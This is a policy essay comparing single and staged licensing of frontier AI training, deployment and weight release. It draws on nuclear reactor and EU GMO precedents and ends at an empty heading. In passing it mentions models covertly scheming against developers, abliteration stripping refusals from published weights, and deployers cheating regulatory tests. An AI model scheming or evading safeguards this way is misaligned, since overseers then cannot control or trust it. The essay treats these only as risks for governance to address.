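# Whether approval of a frontier AI training run should cover later deployment and release

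## The stages from training run to release, and what a licence can cover

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic make one by running a very large computation, the training run, on thousands of specialised chips. The run produces a set of numbers, the weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run and alter the model. Some people who want governments to control this technology propose a training approval, meaning permission that a developer must get from a public body, perhaps an international one, before starting the run.

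After training a model, a developer uses it internally, sells access to it, lets customers adapt it and sometimes publishes the weights. A law that requires permission to train therefore has to specify which of these later activities the permission covers. The law might require the developer to commit to all its later plans when it applies, or to seek further permission once the model exists.

### The life of a model

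Gregory Smith, a policy analyst at the RAND Corporation, gives the simplest division. His *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024) divides the process into three stages: acquiring the hardware, training the model and deploying it. These stages show where a licence might apply, but they are too coarse for deciding how far one licence should extend, because "deployment" covers both a service that the developer can switch off and a model file that anyone can download.

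During planning, the model has no weights yet. The developer decides on the size of the run and the data, and finds the chips, which it may own or rent from a cloud company. It can still drop the project and lose only the money it has committed. A public body that examines the project at this point can review plans and forecasts, but there is no model to test.

The model's weights start as random numbers, and it acquires its abilities as the run works through the training data. The weights sit on a cluster that the developer owns or rents from a cloud company. During the run the developer saves copies, called checkpoints, which matter for a licence because a half-finished model may already be capable. The developer can stop the run and delete what it has produced, losing the computing time already spent, but it can't undo a theft. Smith describes a rival country stealing a finished model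 from a poorly secured cluster, and argues from this case that rules on deployment alone would miss part of the danger.

The next stage is post-training, which is further training after the initial run. The developer uses it to make the raw model usable, strengthen skills such as programming, and build in some of the safeguards, such as refusing requests for help with weapons. One run can yield many post-trained versions. The developer still holds all of them and can go back to an earlier checkpoint if a version turns out badly. But post-training changes the weights, so an approval drafted around "the run" may or may not cover the resulting versions. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, addresses this by proposing restrictions that cover a whole model family as soon as any checkpoint, from any phase of training,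 is substantially more capable than the last model to have gone through the proposed process.

The first people to use a new model are usually the developer's own staff. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) puts this period of internal use at weeks or months. Anthropic had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced abilities relevant to cyberattack, available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. During this period the developer still holds the weights and can shut the model down. But a shutdown would not undo what the model has already done. Code it wrote may be running in the company's systems, and its work may have gone into training its successor. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing this stage, recommends that before internal use, developers test for scheming, meaning a model's covert pursuit of aims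 its developers did not intend.

It isn't obvious where training ends and internal use begins. Under annawang's scheme, any work with a checkpoint counts as use except safety testing and continued training of the checkpoint's own weights. A legislature could draw the line elsewhere, and its choice would matter to developers.

In hosted deployment, outsiders use the model over a network while the weights remain on servers that the developer controls. Partnership on AI's *Deployment Guidance* distinguishes this from publication by who possesses the model. Customers of a hosted service don't possess it, so the developer can monitor and restrict their use. It can filter requests, close accounts, and replace or withdraw the model. It cannot control the answers that customers have already received, and a competitor may have used them to train another model to have some of the same abilities, which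 is called distillation.

Some developers also sell fine-tuning access. The customer supplies data, the developer trains a variant of the model on it, and the customer uses the variant without receiving its weights. Deleting a variant is easy, but fine-tuning access creates a difficulty for whoever examined the original model, because customers may now be using a great many variants that no examiner has seen.

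Once a developer releases a model's weights openly, anyone can download, run and modify the model. The developer can take down its own download page, but it cannot recall the copies. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, treats weak safeguards for "irreversible release" as a separate gap from the lack of controls on training and internal deployment.

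Models keep changing after release. The developer of a hosted model modifies its own copy and can restore the previous version if something goes wrong. Once the weights are public, anyone who has them can change the model, including by removing its safeguards. One technique, abliteration, alters the weights so that the model stops refusing requests. The developer can't fix other people's copies by fixing its own.

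Retirement also differs between hosted and published models. A developer retires a hosted model by turning off the service, and can then archive or delete the weights. A published model has no retirement date, because other people can keep running their copies for as long as they like after the developer stops maintaining it.

### What a licence consists of

A licence is permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids. It normally comes with conditions, a duration and a sanction for breach, and each of these can be narrow or broad.

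In a hypothetical case, a developer asks an authority to approve a $5 billion training run. The developer plans to offer the finished model as a hosted service, let customers fine-tune it, and publish the weights a year later.

A licence has to specify an act and who may carry it out. The narrowest licence would allow one particular developer to carry out one particular training run in one particular data centre. Different companies might hold different licences. In Smith's example, Microsoft would hold a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one licence to train a model there and another to offer it to customers.

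Conditions are the duties that come with the permission. Smith's list of possible conditions includes protecting the weights against theft, testing the model's abilities at regular intervals during training and again before deployment, and monitoring inputs and outputs once customers are using it. Several of these concern things that do not yet exist when the developer applies. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes how developers combine safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring, so that the failure of one does less damage. If the service's safety depends partly on filters and monitoring that the developer will build later, an authority deciding before the run can examine only the plans for them.

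How long a licence lasts affects which later stages it can cover. It could end on the last day of the run, last for a fixed number of years, or continue for as long as the developer keeps the weights. If it ends with the run, the authority has no power over a fine-tuning service that opens eight months later, unless another law grants it.

An authority might respond to a breach by fining the developer, or by suspending or withdrawing the licence. Withdrawal is a strong measure against a hosted service, because the developer can switch the service off. It is weak once the weights are published, because nobody can switch off the copies, however severely the authority punishes the developer. Whether a breach can be corrected may therefore depend only on whether it is discovered before or after publication.

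Suppose now that publication of the weights is what worries the authority most. It can deal with that later act in three ways.

The authority can approve training and later release in a single decision, based on the developer's commitments. For example, the developer might state in its application that it will publish the model only after twelve months, and only if tests show that the model's ability to help with biological weapons stays below a stated level. The authority then treats any departure from this plan as a breach.

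The authority can attach a condition that applies for as long as the licence lasts, requiring the developer to test each new version, report serious incidents and withhold the weights if a test result is too high. The authority sets this duty rather than taking it from the applicant's plan, and the duty can cover versions that nobody had in mind at the start. The developer applies the condition itself, and the authority checks that it has done so.

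Or it can require the developer to apply again, this time for a release approval. (The same device before the hosted service opens would be a deployment approval.)

Much of the difference is in what happens when the authority does nothing. A developer under a promise or a continuing condition goes ahead if it believes it has complied, while one that must apply again has to wait. A fresh application also lets the authority judge the actual model rather than a forecast of it, and change its mind, which is what an investor in a $5 billion run would fear.

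Smith describes designs close to the last two. One is a single licence, granted before development begins, that the developer keeps only by meeting requirements throughout training and deployment. The other uses separate licences for separate stages. He also describes a design in which the developer would need a licence only to deploy, and to get it would have to show that it had trained the model safely and securely. The $5 billion run could go ahead without a licence, and the developer would learn at the end whether its precautions had been good enough.

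A continuing condition can also impose some of the delay of a fresh application. Under annawang's proposal, the developer files a hash, a short fingerprint of a checkpoint's exact weights, with an auditor, and must then wait before using that checkpoint internally for anything but safety testing. The required wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. The developer needs no new approval when the wait ends, so this is still a continuing condition.

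### Where things stand in December 2026

No international training licence exists, and the broadest recent appeal by governments for control of frontier models stops well short of one. The President of the Republic of Finland published that appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), on 21 September with the names of leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. By the next day there were 21 countries, as Stanciuc reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026).

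The signatories asked companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to the expertise needed to evaluate models. They also asked members of the United Nations to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability that requires further safeguards or a halt.

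The leaders do not propose in the Call that a developer should need permission to train. They also do not specify who could block a model that tested badly, or whether "deployment" includes a developer's internal use. Convening states is a much weaker measure than licensing, and a meeting held after a threshold is crossed takes place when the model already exists. The United States and China had not signed, which matters because, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes, companies based in those two countries develop most of the leading models. Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed either.

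Britain, France and Japan did sign a later text. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states and nine companies as signatories on 9 November, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories committed to more at the early stages than the September signatories had. They agreed to comply with safety standards across a model's whole life, under the oversight of national authorities. The developers also undertook to have ways of shutting down model operations "within their control", including during training and internal use. That qualification excludes every copy of a published model. On publication, the signatories only acknowledged the benefits of open-weight development and the risk that people will remove safeguards. They created no approval requirement for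 training and, as Stanciuc observed in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), set no shared limits on risk.

National law could require approval for training sooner. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez are promoting a bill under which developers would need a permit from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence to work on "advanced" AI. Wilkins's *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (2026) reports that the head of the department would define "advanced" and could move the threshold as the technology progressed, and that the worst offenders would face 20 years in prison. The bill has not become law. Britain has no statute on frontier AI safety. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to use the country's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". EconoTimes'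 *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) lists its elements as human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks.

### Four answers to the $5 billion application

People who have thought about how far approval should extend would handle the invented application in four main ways.

- One view is that the authority should decide everything before training, so that a single approval also settles the hosted service, the fine-tuning and the publication of the weights.
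- On a second view the developer needs a separate approval for each of training, deployment and open release, and applies for each when it is ready to take that step.
- A third would have an international body decide whether the run may go ahead and leave each state to decide about deployment.
- The fourth is to leave training free and review the finished model before release, the point that the US government chose for the voluntary framework that was nearly final in July 2026, as Hess reported in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (2026).

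## First view: one approval before training should settle deployment and release

On this view, a developer that wins approval for the $5 billion training run and keeps to the plan in its application needs no further approval to deploy or release the model.

### The case for deciding early

The authority's bargaining position is strongest before anyone has paid for computing time. A developer that cannot train without approval will move the run to a more secure data centre or drop a category of training data to get it. Once the model exists, employees, customers and lenders are waiting for it, and a refusal means giving up a model that people can already see working. Senator Hubert Humphrey raised this worry about nuclear reactors in 1954. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Power Reactor Co. v. Electricians* (1961), he feared that a company would get a construction permit easily and invest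 heavily, and that the regulator would then feel obliged to let it operate to avoid wasting the investment.

What the developer plans to do with the model also determines what it has to get right during the run. Suppose it will publish the weights. The filters and account monitoring of a hosted service will then protect nobody, so if the model must not know how to grow a dangerous pathogen, the surest course is to keep that material out of the training data, and the developer can only do that before the run uses the data. A developer that will only ever host the model can lean more on filters, but it must guard the weights against theft for as long as it holds them. An authority that doesn't know which plan it is approving can't tell whether the precautions are good enough. (It could demand the strictest version of everything from everyone, at some cost to developers who never meant to publish.)

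Investors need an early answer too. Few people will lend $5 billion towards a model that may turn out to be illegal to sell, and those who do will charge for the risk. Electricity industry witnesses similarly told Congress in 1954 that it was unfair that a company could spend large sums on a reactor and then be denied the right to run it, and that this risk would discourage private investment. Congress left the bill as it was, and the industry tried again the following year and failed.

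Alex Mark, a legal researcher, and Aaron Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, come close to this view in *Governing AI R&D* (2025). They ask which American constitutional objections a licensing law would have to overcome. This law would require developers to make "a safety case for model release before development even commences". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Mark and Scher think mandatory standards should apply from the moment a developer conceives of a model.

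They would not let that early case settle everything, though. Their scheme also controls training, publication of the weights and customers' access over a network, and it is partly patterned on drug approval, where the regulator is involved at every stage. So they support making a developer justify release before it trains, but not excusing it from ever having to justify release again.

### The sunk-cost argument

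That further idea needs a reason to distrust decisions made after the training money has been spent, and an example with invented figures gives one. Suppose training costs $5 billion. The finished model is worth $20 billion to everyone who gains from it if it is sold, and nothing if the authority keeps it off the market. The authority estimates the expected harm from selling the model (the probability of each kind of damage multiplied by its size) and approves if the gain exceeds that harm plus any costs not yet incurred.

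Before training, the authority can still avoid losing the 5, so it refuses if expected harm exceeds 15. Once training is done, the 5 is lost whatever the authority decides, so it refuses only if expected harm exceeds 20.

| Expected harm | Net gain from approving before training | Net gain from approving after training |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20 − 5 − 12 = 3 | 20 − 12 = 8 |
| 17 | 20 − 5 − 17 = −2 | 20 − 17 = 3 |
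| 22 | 20 − 5 − 22 = −7 | 20 − 22 = −2 |

A project with an expected harm between 15 and 20, such as 17, is refused early and approved late.

The later authority is right to ignore the 5, which can't be recovered, and approval is the better choice at that point. It is therefore not committing the sunk-cost fallacy, which is to keep spending because one has already spent. But training and selling the model together leave the world 2 worse off, and one decision at the start would have prevented that. A developer that can foresee the late approval has a strong incentive to train.

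The range of projects that get through in this way is as wide as the cost of training. If the run cost 1, the range would go only from 19 to 20. There would be no such range if the authority applied a fixed limit on harm and gave no weight to anyone's losses.

The obvious reply is that the later authority knows more. An expected harm of 17 could mean a certain harm of 17, or an even chance of 4 or 30. Suppose it means the second, and tests on the finished model will reveal which harm to expect. The authority allows the run, at a cost of 5. Half the time the tests point to a harm of 4, and the model goes on sale for a gain of 16. The other half, they point to 30, and the authority keeps the model off the market. The average gain is 8, or 3 after subtracting the cost of training. Refusing at the outset yields nothing, so the early refusal that looked prudent in the table gives up a worthwhile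 project.

Suppose the tests give the right answer with probability *q* for either kind of model. If the authority sells the model after a good result and withholds it after a bad one, the average outcome is 13*q* − 10. That is 3 when the tests are perfect and zero when *q* is 10/13, or about 77%. Below 77%, early refusal is better. Below about 62%, the tests are so weak that the later authority approves the model even after a bad result, and the average outcome is again a loss of 2.

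Better information matters even more for projects that the authority would approve early. Suppose there is a three-in-four chance that a model will do no harm and a one-in-four chance that it will do 40. The expected harm is 10, which is low enough that an authority that must settle everything beforehand approves the project, and one time in four it authorises the sale of a very dangerous model. Waiting for a perfect test raises the average gain from 5 to 10. The case for a single approval therefore depends on whether tests after training improve on the forecast by enough to outweigh the pressure to approve a model once money has been spent on it. That depends on how far anyone can predict a model's abilities before training it.

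### Reactor licensing in the United States

American reactor law is a test of the sunk-cost argument against two-stage approval, because Congress adopted a two-stage procedure. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, a company obtained a construction permit, built its plant, and then applied for a licence to operate it. By the time the regulator made its final decision, the company had spent most of the money.

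The first contested case began on 7 January 1956, when the Power Reactor Development Company applied to build a fast breeder, a reactor that produces more nuclear fuel than it uses, on Lake Erie about 35 miles from Detroit. The Atomic Energy Commission granted a provisional construction permit that August, although its own safety advisers had been noncommittal at best. Three trade unions objected. They wanted the Commission to make its full safety finding before construction, partly because they did not trust it to judge safety impartially once an enormous sum had been invested. An appeal court agreed with them about the timing in June 1960, but the Supreme Court reversed that ruling on 12 June 1961.

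Justice Brennan, writing for the majority, held that at the permit stage the Commission needed only reasonable assurance that a reactor of the "general type" could run safely at that site, and could make the definitive finding later. He made the argument from better information, writing that reactor designs were changing quickly and that engineers might solve a problem that looked insuperable "perhaps in the very process of construction itself". On sunk costs, he answered that the Commission had no legal authority to take the investment into account and that the company was building at its own risk. Even with a licence, the company would have to raise the reactor's power in steps, with a public hearing at each.

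Justice Douglas, joined by Justice Black, thought this unrealistic. He wrote that once a company had invested millions, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant", both because of the desire to save the investment and because "[n]o agency wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant.'"

The company got its high-power licence in December 1965, more than nine years after the permit. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fermi* page, a metal plate came loose in October 1966 and blocked the coolant flow, and two fuel assemblies began to melt. Operators shut the reactor down by hand, with no abnormal release of radiation. It restarted three years and nine months later, and in November 1972 the company decided to decommission it. This outcome does not prove either side right, because the final review did not prevent the failure even with a finished reactor to inspect, and it is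 hard to see how a 1956 review of the general type of design would have done so.

Douglas returned to the subject in a 1974 dissent, when the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear *Morningside Renewal Council, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission*, a challenge to a small research reactor at Columbia University in Manhattan. The Commission's licensing board had refused the operating licence because no general safety standards existed for reactors of that kind, but the Commission's appeal board had overruled the refusal. Douglas quoted a 1971 study by Bronstein, which found that the conversion of a power plant's construction permit into an operating licence "has been automatic".

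If that is right, it may be because the regulator was unwilling to waste finished plants, or because the builders corrected defects as the regulator pointed them out, so that the plants deserved their licences by the end. A record of approvals can't show which explanation is correct, but it is relevant to the claim about investors. By 1961 the Commission had granted nine provisional permits for developmental power reactors, so the risk of late refusal had not stopped companies from building, perhaps because they never took it very seriously.

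### Shoreham

A more telling case would be a finished plant that could not meet an important rule. The Long Island Lighting Company built one at Shoreham, in Suffolk County, New York. The New York State Comptroller's *Disposition of the Shoreham Nuclear Power Plant* (1996) reports that the estimated cost was $65 million to $75 million when the company announced the project in April 1965, and $560 million when it got its construction permit in 1973. The finished plant cost $5.6 billion, including about $2 billion in borrowing costs. The company attributed most of the increase and the delay to design changes that tightening federal rules required.

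One of the new rules followed the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, when Congress and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over reactor licensing, made an adequate emergency plan a condition of an operating licence. The county's chief executive had spoken in favour of the construction permit in 1970, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York in *Long Island Lighting Co. v. County of Suffolk* (1986). In 1983 the county withdrew from emergency planning. The county and the state argued that people living around the plant could not evacuate safely in an accident.

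The Commission then changed its rule, effective December 1987. A company could now submit its own plan, and the Commission would presume that local officials would generally follow it in a real emergency. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1988) explained that Congress had not meant local non-participation to stop "substantially completed nuclear power plants" from being licensed if the company's plan was adequate. Only two such plants were then awaiting a licence, Shoreham, and Seabrook in New Hampshire. Harmon & Weiss (1987), lawyers for the Union of Concerned Scientists, had already told the Commission that its staff wanted to abandon a safety regulation "rather than deny an operating license".

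That looks very like the momentum Douglas had described, but the rule has a respectable defence. Congress had provided for company plans in 1980, before the county withdrew. The Commission denied that cost was a motive and said that the new rule guaranteed no plant a licence. The First Circuit's *Commonwealth of Massachusetts v. United States of America* (1988) upheld the rule and found nothing in the rule's text that allowed economic considerations. But the court was judging whether the rule was lawful and reasonable, and an agency can adopt a reasonable rule just when two expensive plants need it. On balance, Shoreham is some evidence that finished plants attract lenient treatment, but it is far from proof.

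In April 1989 the Commission voted 4–0 to let Shoreham run at full power, as the Los Angeles Times' *Shoreham Gets OK to Operate at Full Power* reported. By then the company had negotiated a settlement under which the plant would never do so. The company would hand the plant to the state for $1, and its customers would pay higher rates. A state authority took over the licence in 1992 and dismantled the plant, which had never sold any electricity.

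The plant never went into service, although $5.6 billion had been spent on it. The state and the county were able to refuse it at that late stage, but the refusal was very expensive, and much of the expense fell on people who had taken no part in the decision. Shareholders absorbed $1.4 billion that the state's utility regulator blamed on mismanagement, and customers were left to pay the other $4.2 billion over 40 years. In 1994 the average household paid an extra $424. The company also added to the expense by running the reactor at up to 5% of its power in August 1985, because it thought a full licence was probable and feared the cost of further delay. The test contaminated the plant, and decommissioning later cost $181.5 million. Irving Like, an opponent of Shoreham, predicted in the Los Angeles Times' *N.Y. A-Plant Is Abandoned Before Opening* that other utilities would be "very mindful"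 of the company's fate.

A single decision in 1973 would probably have approved Shoreham's operation as well as its construction. A regulator determined to settle everything in advance could have looked at the shape of Long Island and asked how people would leave. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later adopted a similar rule, which requires a company seeking early approval of a site to identify its unusual physical features. But in 1973 emergency planning was mostly voluntary, and the Three Mile Island accident, which changed people's minds, was six years away. Whether the probable approval counts in favour of the first view depends on whether Shoreham should have run, which the county disputed.

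### The combined licence

In 1989 the Commission adopted a procedure much closer to the first view, in which a combined licence authorises construction and operation in one decision. The applicant supplies a far more complete design than the old construction permit required, and the licence lists inspections and tests that the finished plant has to pass. The operator may not load fuel until the Commission finds that the plant has passed them.

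So part of the second stage survives, but it is narrower. The Commission checks whether the company built what it promised, and doesn't reconsider whether the plant should exist. Emergency exercises test how people behave, which can't be checked from a drawing. In a memo from soon after the change, Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff were still considering whether the timing of these exercises could be separated from the "authorization to operate" under a combined licence.

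Two projects tested the procedure at full scale, and both went badly for reasons that had little to do with licensing. The owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia received combined licences for two new reactors in February 2012. The reactors entered service in July 2023 and April 2024 and cost more than $30 billion in total, against an early estimate of about $14 billion. The owners of the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina received their licences a few weeks after Vogtle's and abandoned construction in 2017, having spent about $9 billion. Neither project met a late refusal of permission to operate. Investors lost a great deal of money even though the combined licence had removed most of the risk that the utilities complained of in 1954.

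This procedure would be very hard to apply to AI. The regulator can write tests for a reactor from the design that engineers build it to, but a developer has no comparable design specifying what its model will be able to do.

### The $5 billion application under a single approval

Suppose the hosted service and fine-tuning in the developer's plan are together worth 18 and carry an expected harm of 6, and publishing the weights adds 2 to the value and 10 to the expected harm. Training costs 5. The whole package has a net value of 20 − 5 − 16 = −1, so the authority refuses it. Without publication, the net value is 18 − 5 − 6 = 7, so a sensible developer drops publication and gets approval. Supporters of the first view expect a single approval before training to give the authority this early leverage.

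A year later the developer has a successful service and asks to publish the model's weights after all. The authority compares a gain of 2 with a harm of 10 and refuses, as it would have done before training. The cost of the run does not affect the comparison at either date. Sunk costs distort the late decision when a refusal would leave the developer with nothing, as at Shoreham, but this developer would still earn money from its hosted service. The argument is therefore a much better reason to decide early whether a model may be sold at all than to decide early whether its weights may be published.

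If the developer had insisted on keeping publication in the plan, the authority could have borrowed from the combined licence. It would have approved publication in advance, provided that the finished model scored below a stated level on tests of help with biological weapons, and after training it would have checked only that score. This is probably the best version of the first view, because it gives investors a fixed target and still uses some of what people learn after training. But it doesn't cover abilities that nobody thought to list. If the model were unexpectedly good at breaking into computer systems, and the approval included no test for that, the developer would still be allowed to publish it.

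Revising the tests between one approval and the next could also be slow. Mark and Scher calculate that an American agency can need up to 208 days just to get clearance to ask companies a new set of questions. They call this delay unacceptable and want Congress to exempt AI licensing from this clearance procedure.

Developers also change their plans. A developer that decides to do less, for instance by never publishing its model, needs no permission. But if it wants to publish six months early, or serve a kind of customer that its application left out, it has to request an amendment, and the authority will decide on it after the model has been built. If most developers need amendments, the single approval becomes a series of approvals, and the authority again faces any pressure from money already spent. The 1954 Act allowed for similar changes by requiring a reactor company to update its original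 application before it could get an operating licence.

The authority may change its mind too, and American law makes a broad early approval harder to withdraw. Mark and Scher explain that a licence can give its holder a legal entitlement, so the government must normally give notice and a hearing before taking it away. Courts have allowed exceptions in emergencies, such as the seizure of diseased food. Mark and Scher leave open whether the government would also owe compensation for the lost investment. They advise legislators to specify when the entitlement begins and to let licences lapse unless renewed.

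The more an early approval covers, the more the developer can claim if the authority later tries to withdraw it. Lenders would rely on that protection when financing the run. If the licence lapsed a year after the run, the authority could more easily stop a model that had proved dangerous, but lenders would have to guess before training whether the authority would renew the licence.

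## Second view: training, deployment and open release each need their own approval

On the second view, the authority decides only about the step the developer is ready to take, so its approval of the $5 billion training run does not cover deployment or open release. Lenders would like a single answer before training, but the authority would then be deciding about a model that nobody has tested.

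### What each approval decides

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes the most detailed design of this kind, which borrows from the US Federal Aviation Administration's procedure for certifying new types of aircraft. A federal agency, perhaps within the Department of Energy, would be the regulator, and each large project would have a board of senior inspectors and independent experts.

Before training, the developer would describe the model's architecture and data, the amount of computation, the security of the data centre and its deployment plans. It would also predict the model's test scores at a series of checkpoints, with a margin of error for each. These predictions are the main evidence about the model's abilities at this stage, and the board would be unlikely to give permission if the reasoning behind them was unsound. If refused, the developer would still have its chips and money. It could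 revise the plan, or train a smaller model without permission, because the procedure normally covers only runs of more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

The board would keep using the predictions during the run. If the checkpoint scores fell outside the margins, the developer would have to revise its forecast and perhaps tighten its security. If the model matched the best existing models a third of the way through the run and looked likely to improve much more, the board could halt the run.

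By the time of the deployment decision, there is a model to test. During the training run, the regulator and the developer would agree on a list of requirements and on the experiments that will show whether the model meets them. These requirements can be as specific as those for aircraft. For example, a two-engine airliner must be able to keep climbing at a gradient of at least 1.2% after it reaches 400 feet on take-off. Aircraft regulators also add special conditions for unusual designs, including 32 for the Airbus A380. An AI regulator could likewise add a requirement when a checkpoint revealed an ability that nobody had predicted. The regulator would have full access to the weights and would repeat a sample of the developer's experiments without saying in advance which ones.

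A developer that fails one of the requirements still has the weights, and can gather more evidence, retrain the model, or ask for a narrower deployment that the requirement doesn't cover. If it meets all the requirements, the regulator issues a list of permitted forms of deployment, and every other form is illegal.

Open release gets less attention. *Certified Safe* treats it as one possible form of deployment. When a developer plans open release, testers should consider fine-tuning the model to bring out its worst behaviour, since anyone who downloads it could do the same. A developer with permission only for a hosted service would presumably need further approval before publishing the model. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security License Requirements*, an unsigned American proposal from about 2023, distinguishes the two more clearly by setting lower requirements for letting people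 use a model through a website than for publishing it.

By the time it decides on open release, the authority may have months of records of how customers used and misused the hosted service. These records are useful but incomplete, because they cover only what people managed to do with the developer's filters in place. If the authority refuses open release, the hosted service continues.

### How the proposals differ

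*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) treats a licence for wide deployment as the more familiar requirement and a licence for development as a possible addition. One reason for the addition is that a model may be stolen, or used by staff and paid testers, before its wide deployment. Another is that some models may never go on general sale, because the developer uses them to produce inventions and sells those instead. The paper cites experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate before testing, and dangerous pathogens, whose American holders must register with the government and accept inspections.

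*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024; posted publicly in 2025) describes how governments might adopt such a system gradually. Companies would first notify the government of large runs, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually need approval in advance. After training, the model would reach a "release gate", at which regulators could demand more tests, safeguards or post-training.

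| Proposal | Before training | After training | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues, 2023 | Possibly a development licence, covering security and risk assessment | Licence for wide deployment | Left open |
| Smith, January 2024 | Licences for the data centre and for the run | Licence to offer the model to customers | Commerce Department, Energy Department or a new agency |
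| *Certified Safe*, August 2024 | Authorisation of the run | Certification for named forms of deployment | A federal AI agency |
| Belfield, September 2024 | Risk assessment, later approval | Release gate | National regulators, with independent assessors |

None of the four has a separate procedure for publishing the weights, so a full three-approval system goes beyond them. Anderljung and colleagues also thought licensing might be too burdensome for the models of 2023. *Certified Safe* allows for starting with approval before deployment and adding approval before training when models become more attractive to thieves.

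Newer American proposals differ on which stages to cover. The Sanders bill would require a permit for development. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* focuses on release, and would make decisions to allow or block a model temporary and as reversible as possible. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) includes both development and deployment among the things governments can constrain in ways that outsiders can audit. In practice, the American government has acted first on deployment. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* describes the government's June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI models as a de facto licensing scheme.

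### Genetically modified organisms in Europe

The European Union has authorised genetically modified organisms in stages since 1990, and its system is the closest working precedent for the second view. The law distinguishes between work in a closed laboratory or factory, experimental release into the environment, and sale.

Under the 2009 directive on contained use, an organisation that works with modified micro-organisms must assess the risk and place the work in one of four classes, each with its own level of containment. (Modified plants and animals in containment come under national law.) For the lowest class, it only has to notify the authority the first time it uses the premises. For the two highest, it needs written consent before it starts, and the authority has 45 or 90 days to reply, depending on whether the premises already have clearance for similar work. The review is mainly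 about whether the containment is good enough for the organism.

A company that wants to plant a modified crop in a trial field needs a different consent, under a 2001 directive. The company applies to the authority in the country where the field is, and has to assess what would happen if the plant spread, crossed with wild relatives or harmed other species. The authority has 90 days to respond, not counting time spent waiting for more information. Its consent covers only that trial, and the company may not sell what it grows there.

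To sell the seed, the company must apply again and include the results of its trials. One country's authority assesses the application, the other countries can object, and if they can't agree, the decision moves to the European level. Consent then applies throughout the Union, but for ten years at most and only for the uses it names. For example, permission to import a maize variety as animal feed doesn't allow farmers to sow it. Under the directive's step-by-step approach, a company may reduce containment only if the results of the previous step support doing so, and consent to a trial doesn't entitle it to consent for sale.

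Training and early internal testing resemble the contained use of genetically modified organisms, and publishing the weights resembles selling seed that buyers can grow for themselves. Hosted deployment is harder to classify. It partly resembles a field trial, because it shows how the model behaves among outsiders while the developer keeps some control. It also resembles a factory that grows modified microbes in closed tanks and sells the insulin they make. The factory needs approval to sell the insulin as a medicine, but it doesn't need permission to release the microbes, because they stay in the tanks. Unlike insulin, which can't be used to regrow the microbe, a hosted model's outputs can be used to train another model to imitate it, a process called distillation.

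The European system also shows how long a staged procedure can take. Pioneer, a seed company, applied in 2001 for permission to sell an insect-resistant maize called 1507 for cultivation. In September 2013 the EU's General Court ruled that the European Commission had unlawfully failed to move the application forward. AI developers would release several generations of models in those twelve years. The delay arose at the marketing stage, where governments disagreed about whether they wanted such crops at all. Merging the stages would have brought that dispute forward to the first field trial without removing the delay.

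Some of the ordinary delay is avoidable. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) point out in *An FDA for AI?* that most of the cost of drug approval comes from the required experiments, not the agency's decision. A careful developer would run many of those experiments anyway. *Certified Safe* proposes saving further time by having the regulator plan the tests while the model trains and check results as they arrive. But it lists the effect of regulatory delay on America's lead in AI among the problems that need significant further work.

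### What can fall between the approvals

A company that keeps its best model for its own researchers may never need a deployment approval. Anderljung and colleagues would license "wide" deployment, and Smith's third licence concerns customers, so under both proposals internal use would depend on the conditions of the earlier licence. If those conditions end when the training run does, internal use after that is unregulated. *Certified Safe* closes this gap by treating internal use as a form of deployment, with lighter requirements on matters such as bias. The unsigned proposal would have the developer keep a new model in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, until the safety checks are complete.

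Either rule is hard to enforce. *Certified Safe* ranks unauthorised deployment among the most serious problems it identifies, whether the developer uses an uncertified model internally or sells customers a different model from the one the regulator tested. Volkswagen similarly installed software in 11 million vehicles that reduced emissions only during laboratory tests, and regulators found out when an employee told them.

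Separate approvals are also a much better safeguard when each has its own trigger. In *Certified Safe*, a project normally enters the process because of the size of its training run, so a developer that got a dangerous model out of a smaller run would escape both the training and deployment reviews. This becomes easier as training methods improve. A 2021 model with 280 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) did worse on a standard test than a 2023 model with 7 billion. The unsigned proposal avoids this gap by applying its later licence to any sufficiently powerful model, however the developer made it. That would also catch someone who had split a large run into pieces to stay below the threshold.

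### When a changed model needs a new approval

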